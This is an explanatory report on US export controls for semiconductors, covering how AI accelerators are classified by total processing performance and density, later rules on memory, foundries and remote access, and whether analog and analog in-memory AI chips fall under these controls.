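# Extending semiconductor export controls from AI accelerators to analog and mixed-signal chips

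## What do chip export controls cover, and what makes a chip analog or mixed-signal?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied them to electronics since the early Cold War. In October 2022 it introduced new controls to limit China's access to AI accelerators and to the machines that make advanced chips. AI accelerators are digital chips that do the matrix arithmetic of AI models, and data-center GPUs are the best known. The rules classify accelerators mainly by total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do.

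An AI accelerator is digital, so its circuits treat a voltage as either a 0 or a 1. An analog chip works with the exact value of a continuously varying voltage or current. A mixed-signal chip has both analog and digital circuits. Weapons, radars and data centers all depend on analog and mixed-signal chips, but the policy debate is mostly about other chips. The term "advanced semiconductors" usually refers to advanced logic chips, memory and GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

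### The signal chain

A radar shows what the different parts do. It sends out a short pulse of radio waves and waits for the reflection. An echo from an aircraft 30 kilometers away comes back after 200 microseconds. The echo is extremely faint because its power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range reduces the returning power to one-sixteenth.

The antenna turns that echo into a tiny voltage, which a low-noise amplifier enlarges. The amplifier sits as close to the antenna as possible because later stages will enlarge any noise it adds along with the echo. A filter then removes frequencies outside the radar's own band, where other transmitters operate. In many radars, a circuit called a mixer next shifts the signal from its original frequency, perhaps 10 billion cycles a second, to a lower one that is easier to measure. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then measures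 the voltage at regular intervals and outputs each measurement as a number. A digital processor compares these numbers with a copy of the transmitted pulse, using the delay to calculate the target's distance and the shift in frequency to calculate its speed.

The outgoing pulse follows the same path in reverse. The processor computes the pulse as a list of numbers, and a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns them into a voltage. A filter smooths the voltage, a mixer raises its frequency, and a power amplifier boosts the signal from thousandths of a watt to watts or kilowatts before it reaches the antenna.

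Chips that generate, amplify or receive radio-frequency signals are called RF chips. Many of those that work at microwave frequencies are monolithic microwave integrated circuits (MMICs), which put a whole microwave circuit on one piece of semiconductor. Makers often build these from gallium arsenide or gallium nitride instead of silicon. Gallium nitride in particular tolerates high voltages and heat. A modern radar that steers its beam electronically can use a great many of these chips, because it may have a set of amplifiers behind each of several hundred or several thousand small antenna elements. The radar also uses supporting chips that don't process the echo, such as the clock chip that times the converters and the regulators that supply every other chip with a steady voltage.

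In this chain, the amplifiers and regulators are analog, the two converters are mixed-signal, and the processor is digital. These categories overlap somewhat, because almost every digital processor contains some analog circuitry, for instance to generate its clock signal.

Little of this is specific to radar. Mobile-phone base stations and laboratory oscilloscopes have nearly the same chain, as do ultrasound scanners, which use sound instead of radio. An AI data center uses analog parts differently, in power regulators that step the supply down to the one volt or so an accelerator runs at, while delivering hundreds of amperes.

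### Resolution and sample rate

Resolution, one of the two main specifications of a converter, is the number of bits in each measurement. A converter with n bits can distinguish 2^n levels, so 3 bits give 8 levels, 12 bits give 4,096 and 16 bits give 65,536. Over a one-volt input range, a 12-bit converter measures in steps of about 240 millionths of a volt, and a 16-bit converter in steps of about 15 millionths.

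A radar needs fine steps because it has to register a strong reflection from a hillside and a weak one from an aircraft at the same time. The hillside's reflection sets the top of the range, and the aircraft's must still register near the bottom. Doubling the distance to the aircraft divides the echo's power by 16 and therefore its voltage by 4, so the radar needs two more bits to measure the echo as finely, all else equal.

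Sample rate is the number of measurements a converter takes per second, expressed in millions (MSPS) or billions (GSPS). A converter must sample at more than twice the signal's bandwidth, which is the width of the frequency range the signal occupies. If it samples more slowly, different frequencies produce identical measurements, and no later processing can separate them. A pulse that occupies 100 megahertz therefore needs more than 200 MSPS.

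A radar's bandwidth determines how close together two objects can be before the radar can no longer tell them apart. The smallest distance it can distinguish is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, which is 1.5 meters at 100 megahertz and 30 centimeters at 500 megahertz. At 500 megahertz, the converter must take more than 1 billion samples per second (1 GSPS). With 12 bits per sample, it produces more than 12 billion bits per second.

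High speed and high resolution are hard to combine in one converter. At high sampling rates, small timing errors and the circuit's own noise obscure the lowest bits, so a converter sold as a 12-bit part may deliver only about nine useful bits when it samples billions of times a second. Slow 16-bit converters are cheap and common, as are fast converters with few bits. The control lists therefore set their limits for converters on speed and resolution in combination.

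### Old processes and long catalogs

Digital chips improve when their transistors shrink, because a digital transistor only has to switch on and off, and a smaller one does that faster and with less energy. Analog circuits gain much less from shrinking. They depend on pairs of transistors that behave identically, and small transistors vary more from one to the next. The newest processes also run below one volt, which leaves little room between the largest signal and the noise. Their transistors would be destroyed by the 48-volt supply that a power regulator might handle. The capacitors and inductors that analog circuits need hardly shrink.

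Most analog chips are therefore made on what the industry calls mature nodes, with features of 65, 130 or 180 nanometers or more, often in plants whose owners paid for the equipment long ago. The latest accelerators are made on processes that their makers label 3 or 4 nanometers. The exceptions among analog chips include some of the fastest converters, which combine analog circuits with a lot of digital processing and use fairly advanced processes. The Congressional Research Service counts mature-node technology among the parts of the supply chain that American controls still leave open to China.

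Analog products also stay on the market for a very long time. Fairchild Semiconductor introduced the 741 amplifier in 1968, and distributors still stock new ones. A company that has certified a circuit for an aircraft, a car or a heart monitor does not want to repeat the tests because a supplier has dropped a part. Customers want many slightly different combinations of voltage, speed, accuracy, noise and temperature range. Manufacturers add new parts faster than they retire old ones, and Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, the two largest American makers, each sell tens of thousands of different parts.

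Analog chip sales were $86.5 billion in 2025, about 11 percent of the whole chip market, according to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit body of chip companies. WSTS's June forecast, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), put them at $95.4 billion in 2026 and $101.7 billion in 2027. Its *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) raised the 2026 figure slightly after second-quarter results. The total market has since run far ahead of the June forecast, and WSTS now expects it to reach $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Analog's share would then fall to about a twentieth because memory sales are growing much faster, though analog sales are themselves growing by roughly 10 percent a year.

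### From item to license

Most American chip exports fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces an exporter's obligations to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. (The last concerns dealings with people who are building weapons of mass destruction.)

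Suppose a company in Massachusetts has an order from Brazil for a data converter. It first has to classify the converter under the Commerce Control List, a catalog of civilian and dual-use items in which each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for AI accelerators, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how, and the remaining digits for the particular entry. Many electronics entries set numerical limits, so the company compares the converter's data sheet with the text. It can also ask the manufacturer for the ECCN, as BIS suggests, or request a ruling, which BIS must give. Companies are allowed to classify their products without asking anyone, but a company that misclassifies a product still needs any license the correct classification requires.

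If the converter matches an entry, the company looks up the entry's reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. It then checks the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. An X in Brazil's row under any of the entry's reasons means the shipment needs a license, unless a license exception applies. Some exceptions depend on the type of item and are available only if the entry lists them; others cover situations such as temporary exports. If none applies, the company applies to BIS for a license or gives up the sale. Exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria follow separate embargo rules instead of this procedure.

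If no entry describes the converter, it is EAR99, a designation BIS calls a "basket" for whatever the list does not specify. An EAR99 item is still under American jurisdiction, but it can usually be exported without a license, and the seller ordinarily need not add the invoice statement about permitted destinations that listed goods require. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* says that most products under the EAR are EAR99 and describes them as generally low-technology consumer goods. That description fits analog chips poorly. A precision amplifier for laboratory instruments is hardly a consumer good, and it may well be EAR99 only because nobody wrote an entry that covers it.

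### Controls on buyers and uses

Only the first three of the EAR's ten general prohibitions depend on the control list and the Country Chart. The other seven deal with conduct rather than the item. Unless a rule specifies otherwise, BIS applies them to everything under its jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. License exceptions mostly do not override them.

The Entity List is the best-known control on end users. BIS adds an organization when it reasonably believes that the organization is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items exporters need a license to supply, often all items subject to the EAR. In that case, an exporter needs a license to sell the listed company even a two-dollar regulator that a washing-machine maker in Shenzhen can buy without one. In September 2025 BIS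 extended the restrictions to any firm in which listed companies own 50 percent or more, but it suspended that rule after trade negotiations with China, currently until January 10, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product, rather than on who the buyer is. BIS once waived the license requirement for dual-use goods if a Chinese military firm wanted them for nonmilitary purposes. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, it tightened the requirements again and revived a Military End User list that names firms in China and Russia, so the buyer's identity was enough to require a license for the goods concerned. As BIS summarizes it, the military rule covers a limited set of items listed in a supplement to the regulations, which does not automatically include an EAR99 amplifier.

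Use-based controls also depend heavily on what the seller knows. An exporter who sees a "red flag" has to investigate. BIS gives the example of an order for 120-volt equipment going to a country that uses 220 volts. Exporters may not deliberately avoid inconvenient information, but without a red flag they can generally rely on what the customer tells them. An order for a few thousand ordinary amplifiers is unlikely to raise a red flag, because they fit almost any electronic product.

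### Other lists, and chips made abroad

Much of the US Commerce Control List is copied from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among about 40 states on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Its members include Russia but not China. The arrangement works by consensus and is not legally binding, so each member puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

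Weapons and many parts specially designed for them are on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under separate, stricter regulations. An exporter must first confirm that an item is not on this list, because the EAR does not cover items under another agency's exclusive jurisdiction. An integrated circuit whose functions are specially designed for a missile can be on the Munitions List, while a general-purpose amplifier on the same circuit board stays under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction.

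Many chips never pass through the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can still put them under American control. According to BIS, the rule applies when a foreign-made item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, which cover different products and destinations. In 2020 BIS wrote one for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, that covered chips any firm anywhere made for it with American tools. A BIS table of the rules shows that this version, which applies to certain companies on the Entity List, can cover any foreign-made item that meets the technology test, if the seller knows one of those companies is involved in the deal. That could include a simple voltage regulator made in Taiwan as well as a processor.

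A separate test covers foreign products that contain American parts, but only when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value. EAR99 amplifiers in a foreign-made radar would usually not count toward that share.

American law can therefore already cover an ordinary analog chip if the buyer is on a restricted list. It is much less clear whether the item-based approach of the accelerator rules would work for tens of thousands of analog products. The accelerator rules have to identify only a few digital products from a handful of companies, and a single measure of arithmetic performance ranks those products fairly well. No comparable measure would rank an amplifier against a regulator or a converter, and manufacturers sell these chips to carmakers and hospitals as well as to weapons factories.

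## How do the controls decide which AI accelerators need a license?

To determine whether an AI accelerator needs a license for China, an exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The chip needs a license if the result is 4,800 or more. BIS has kept this threshold since October 2022 but has changed nearly all the rules around it, mostly because chip designers and their Chinese customers kept finding legal ways to get the computing power anyway.

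### Why the rules measure arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave largely military reasons for the original rule. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles. The agency also cited mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put more weight on large AI models when it revised the rule, because it expected them to help with target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks.

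One commenter objected that, according to research, Chinese military systems rely mainly on older and less sophisticated chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not use the most advanced chips, but it called those chips critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design weapons.

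That answer is more convincing for supercomputers than for missiles. Simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a hypersonic vehicle takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, but BIS gave no example in its reply of a missile that carries a chip near the 4,800 threshold. The rationale also includes radar and electronic warfare, where amplifiers and converters must capture a signal before an accelerator can process it.

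### The 2022 test and the chips that passed under it

Under the 2022 version of ECCN 3A090, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800. For example, a chip could reach this with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Second, it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic with ordinary working memory. This interconnect speed matters for AI because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly send each other intermediate results.

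Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. These figures are so close to the thresholds that BIS probably based the thresholds on this chip.

Accelerators usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which kind of arithmetic the manufacturer advertises. For example, the A100 does 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which again gives a score of 4,992.

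The weakness was in the second condition. Nvidia made the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic performance but an interconnect of only 400 GB/s, and sold it in China without a license. It did the same with its next and much faster chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had an arithmetic score more than three times the threshold. These sales were legal, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out.

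Exporters also complained that the calculation was unclear. BIS received comments that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The 2022 text used the highest bit length of any input or output, which was awkward because many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits. It also had a clause on chips that compute with analog signals, but BIS dropped that clause in the rewrite.

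### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition and defined the arithmetic properly. (In its reply to one commenter it said it was keeping the interconnect condition, but the new thresholds contain nothing of the kind.) The new measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is often the number on the data sheet. Bit length is now the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on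 a chip and uses the highest score if the chip supports several bit lengths.

The score is a theoretical peak, based on the highest speed the manufacturer claims, excluding any gain from skipping zeros in a matrix. Skipping zeros roughly doubles some chips' speed on suitable data, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure. Nvidia's brochure for the H200 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second on that basis. The regulation counts half of that, so the H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X does about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 20,800.

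### Performance density

Removing the interconnect condition brought the A800 and H800 under control, but buyers could still get around the rule by buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold, and CSET thinks officials wanted to lower it to 1,600. That change alone would have covered discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming cards, which the government did not want to control.

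BIS responded by adding a second number, performance density. It equals TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar transistors (in practice, those made at about 16 nanometers or below). A newer chip does more arithmetic per square millimeter, so density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is.

Suppose a designer divided an H100, whose die measures 814 square millimeters, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still apply. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 has a TPP of 125 × 16 = 2,000 on a die about the size of the H100's. Its density is 2.5, and it needs no license under 3A090.

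The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives these thresholds:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips in paragraph a face the strictest rules. Those in paragraph b can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For China, the exporter has to notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can object.

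Applied to the chips mentioned so far, plus one that Nvidia designed after the 2023 rule, the thresholds give these results:

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 2.5 | Below the thresholds |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the thresholds |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
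| AMD MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | Not needed | 3A090.a |

Nvidia built the H20 for China on the same large die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units switched off. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. At that TPP, the controls would cover the chip only if its performance density were at least 3.2. Its density is only 2.9 because the switched-off silicon still counts as area.

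TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model answers a question, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every word or so it produces. The H20's bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, higher than the H100's 3,350. In April 2025 the government stopped relying on the thresholds and told Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. It began granting those licenses a few months later.

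### Products the thresholds catch by accident

A chip's intended market also matters. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. Above 4,800, such chips can use the notification procedure. According to CSET, Nvidia could sell its RTX 4090 gaming card to China only through this procedure, and it produced a slower version, the RTX 4090D, for Chinese buyers. Officials and lawyers judge a chip's intended market by features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and by the company's advertising.

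A manufacturer also cannot avoid the controls by soldering several weak chips onto one board. CSET explains that the regulations define an integrated circuit so broadly that the exporter has to add up the scores of everything on the board. A chip might also match a different entry on the list, for instance because it has encryption functions. BIS therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, which apply the accelerator controls to any product in those entries that reaches the same performance. But BIS told one commenter that it had never meant to cover routers and switches, however fast the chips inside them.

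Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, are a harder case. BIS's list of examples for 3A090 includes graphics processors, neural processors and several other types, but not CPUs, although its list for a much broader and milder anti-terrorism control does. CSET later analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and concluded that BIS probably either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect any to reach the threshold for years. But some already had, and CSET found that three models of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license for China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon data-center processors appeared to fall into the notification category.

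These products exceeded the threshold because their designers had added circuits for multiplying matrices. CPU makers seldom publish a figure for operations per second, so CSET calculated it for most of the processors by multiplying operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But processors have a base clock speed and a faster boost speed, and BIS had not said which to use. A 64-core processor that does 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle has a TPP of about 3,000 at a boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz and about 2,000 at a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz. The 2,400 threshold lies between the two, so whether the processor needs a license can depend on which clock speed the exporter uses.

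There is still a case for controlling CPUs. Cloud companies already run AI models on them, and CSET notes that Chinese firms could use more CPUs for this work and keep their scarce accelerators for training new models. But CSET also expects American designers to respond by disabling the matrix circuits and selling the rest of the chip, and Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors before they are cut off. Intel made 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China. The CPU case suggests that even a good measure needs regular review, because products that were far below the threshold when BIS wrote the rule can later reach it.

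### The control on memory

Accelerators get their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. A Chinese company that designs its own accelerator needs HBM too. HBM does no arithmetic, so regulators cannot use TPP to classify it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended 3A090 to memory with a separate measure, memory bandwidth density.

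The exporter divides the memory's bandwidth in GB/s by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. Memory above 2 GB/s per square millimeter needs a license for export to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. An HBM3 stack, the type used with the H100, can deliver about 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, or more than 7 GB/s per square millimeter. A memory chip for a gaming card might deliver 64 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimeters, or about 0.4. Because the gap is so wide, there is little dispute over whether a product needs a license.

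The HBM control applies to memory sold by itself. When a manufacturer packages HBM with a processor, and processing is the main function of the combined product, the exporter uses TPP and performance density to classify it instead. HBM attached to a simple control chip still counts as memory, so adding a token piece of logic doesn't change the classification.

### Who has to prove what a chip is

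All of these numbers come from the company that designed the chip, so they can't be relied on when the designer is trying to get around the rule. For example, a Chinese firm might order accelerators from a foundry in Taiwan, which makes chips to other companies' designs. CSET's analysis of the 2023 rule pointed out that foundries had no technology for working out TPP or density from the design files they receive, and mostly had to believe their customers. Under the 2023 rule, foundries had to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign and investigate further.

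In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof by rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors, the regulations now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, and the customer's word is no longer enough to show otherwise. Most analog chips are made with older processes, so the presumption does not apply to them.

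A foundry can overcome the presumption if a BIS-approved designer provides a data sheet or statement listing a TPP and density below the limits. For now, BIS also accepts these documents from "authorized" designers. These companies must be based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report information about them to BIS. After December 31, 2026, such a company must also have applied for full approval, and its temporary status ends 180 days after the application.

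Without a trusted designer, a finished chip still needs no license if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry either packages it itself outside the embargoed countries or sends it to an approved packaging company. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The eCFR text gives no separate figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

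Instead of counting the transistors, the foundry can multiply the area of the die by the greatest number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If that number is 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters can hold at most 25 billion transistors, and the chip passes because it is below the 30 billion threshold. A die of 350 square millimeters could hold 35 billion, so the foundry would need a closer estimate from the design file to show that the true number is below the threshold.

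This is a much cruder test than TPP. A large chip for network equipment might fail it without doing any AI work, and its maker would then need an approved designer's statement to sell it freely. But a foundry can apply the test with facts it already has, which it could not do with TPP. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

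### Which countries, and which applications BIS approves

The 2022 rule applied to China, including Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, where BIS feared that buyers would pass chips on. It also required a license almost anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. In CSET's example, a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba would probably be refused an H100, while a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably get one.

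In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls much further through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced accelerators and a new control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain AI models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in place. In August 2026, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations still showed a license requirement for 3A090.a chips to every destination in the world.

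A BIS rule of November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster describes it, rescinds most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, and returns to the earlier country groups. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but excludes customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The only global element that remains is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which still applies to shipments of foreign-made accelerators to any destination.

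Until January 15, 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny most applications to send these chips to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X, at 6,000 GB/s, is only narrowly below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which exceeds the limit.

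The license threshold is still a TPP of 4,800, but the level at which BIS presumes denial is now more than four times as high. The H200 has over six times the TPP of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling without a license nine months earlier. Memory bandwidth now counts too, though it was not part of the 2022 or 2023 thresholds for processors.

To qualify, the chip must already be on sale in the United States. The applicant must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP the company has shipped to American customers in the same product. The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must explain how it will prevent those users from accessing them remotely. An independent American laboratory must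 also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the specifications, which under the 2023 rule could be taken from the manufacturer's brochure.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, even if the chip is identical. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

### Access from a distance

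None of these thresholds prevented Chinese companies from renting chips instead of buying them. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model on accelerators in Malaysia without any chips entering China. CSET identified this gap in its analysis of the 2023 rule. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on it at the time, and a rule followed three years later. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report on the new rule, mentions Megaspeed International, a data-center company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

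*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is an interim final rule rather than a proposal, so it took effect on publication, November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

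The rule requires a license, anywhere in the world, when a seller knows that accelerators will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. It defines significant as more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. BIS explained in 2023 that 3A090 judges the performance of a single chip, but the rule now also applies TPP to whole data centers.

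A data center that buys chips to serve other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. American chips in a foreign-made server count however small their share of the server's value. Operators already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also includes statements on whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

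The 12 million limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster is already advising companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

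## Do the AI chip rules reach chips that compute with analog signals?

The limits on single chips and on whole data centers both depend on total processing performance (TPP), which assumes a chip that multiplies numbers digitally. Some AI chips do this arithmetic with currents, voltages or light instead. ECCN 3A090 had a paragraph for such chips from October 2022, but BIS removed it in the 2023 rewrite. The current text can be read two ways, and a chip that needs a license for export to China under one reading may not need one under the other. So far, few analog chips are fast enough for the difference to matter.

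### How a memory array multiplies

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying large tables of weights by lists of inputs. A digital chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which often takes more energy than multiplying them. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes this traffic between memory and processor as a growing limit on the speed and efficiency of digital computers. Analog in-memory computing avoids much of this traffic by multiplying inside the memory.

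The memory is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, which is how easily current passes through it. In resistive memory, a voltage pulse forms or breaks a thin conducting path through an insulator. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) also lists magnetic and ferroelectric devices, and notes that one type can replace another.

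Suppose the array has to multiply a matrix with the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) by the inputs 1 and 2. The correct answers are 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The designer lets 10 microsiemens of conductance stand for one unit of weight, and 0.1 volts for one unit of input. Two DACs put 0.1 and 0.2 volts on the two input wires. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Currents that meet on the same output wire add up without any further circuitry:

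Output 1: 0.1 V × 20 µS + 0.2 V × 30 µS = 2 µA + 6 µA = 8 µA

Output 2: 0.1 V × 10 µS + 0.2 V × 40 µS = 1 µA + 8 µA = 9 µA

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) on each output wire turns the current back into a number. In one step, a two-by-two array does four multiplications and two additions, and a 256-by-256 array does 65,536 multiplications. To represent a negative weight, designers commonly use two devices and subtract one current from the other.

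The result is only as accurate as the conductances. If the 40-microsiemens device drifts to 38, the second output falls from 9 to 8.6 microamperes, an error of more than 4 percent. The converters also limit precision. The product of two 8-bit numbers can have 16 bits, and adding 256 such products can require 8 more, so an exact reading of one output would need a 24-bit ADC. Converters with that resolution are far too slow, so designers typically keep about 8 bits and accept the rounding error. Even then, the converters can use much of the power that the array saves.

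Designers can recover some precision by splitting numbers into smaller pieces, a technique called bit slicing. For example, they might store an 8-bit weight in two 4-bit devices and feed in the input one bit at a time. A digital circuit then combines the partial results. The chip usually has more digital circuitry for the steps between multiplications, so most analog AI chips are mixed-signal chips, which researchers often call hybrid.

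An array can also solve equations. If an engineer connects amplifiers in a feedback loop and feeds in currents of 8 and 9 microamperes, the circuit settles at 0.1 and 0.2 volts (apart from a change of sign), the input voltages that would have produced those currents. *Tutorial* (2022), an introduction to these circuits, covers this and several related matrix problems. Photonic chips multiply with light. A modulator dims a beam in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it.

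### The analog paragraph of 2022

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security divided a chip's circuits into three groups. Paragraph a.1 covered processors that run instructions, a.2 covered simpler digital units such as multiply-accumulate circuits, and a.3 covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units. Under a.4, the exporter added the scores for all three groups, so a designer could not stay below the limit by splitting the work between digital and analog circuits.

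The technical notes defined the simpler units very broadly, as having inputs, outputs, and optionally adjustable weights, any of which could be an analog signal. The notes listed analog multipliers, memristors (resistive memory devices), photonics, spiking units (which imitate the pulses of nerve cells), and spintronics and magnonics (which use magnetic properties of materials). Hardly any of these technologies had reached the market as AI accelerators in 2022, so BIS was planning mostly for future products.

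An analog voltage has no bit length, so BIS assigned it a length of 8 bits. Exporters multiplied the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by 8 and compared the result with 4,800, the same threshold as for digital chips, which made the limit 600 trillion operations per second. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) gives the limit as 38,400 trillion, which is 4,800 multiplied by 8 instead of divided by 8, and therefore 64 times too high.

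Gupta and Reddie's summary also lists the interconnect speed of 600 GB/s as a separate ground for control, but under the rule no chip was controlled unless it met that condition. The condition probably made the analog paragraph almost useless, because analog in-memory chips save energy by keeping their weights in place, and a fast one can therefore work with a slow connection. A chip that did 1,000 trillion analog operations per second would have scored 8,000, but with a connection of 64 GB/s it would have needed no license under 3A090. Gupta and Reddie make this argument about a digital product, the wafer-sized WSE-2 from the American company Cerebras. They point out that the speed of outside connections loses its relevance when the data and the computation share one piece of silicon.

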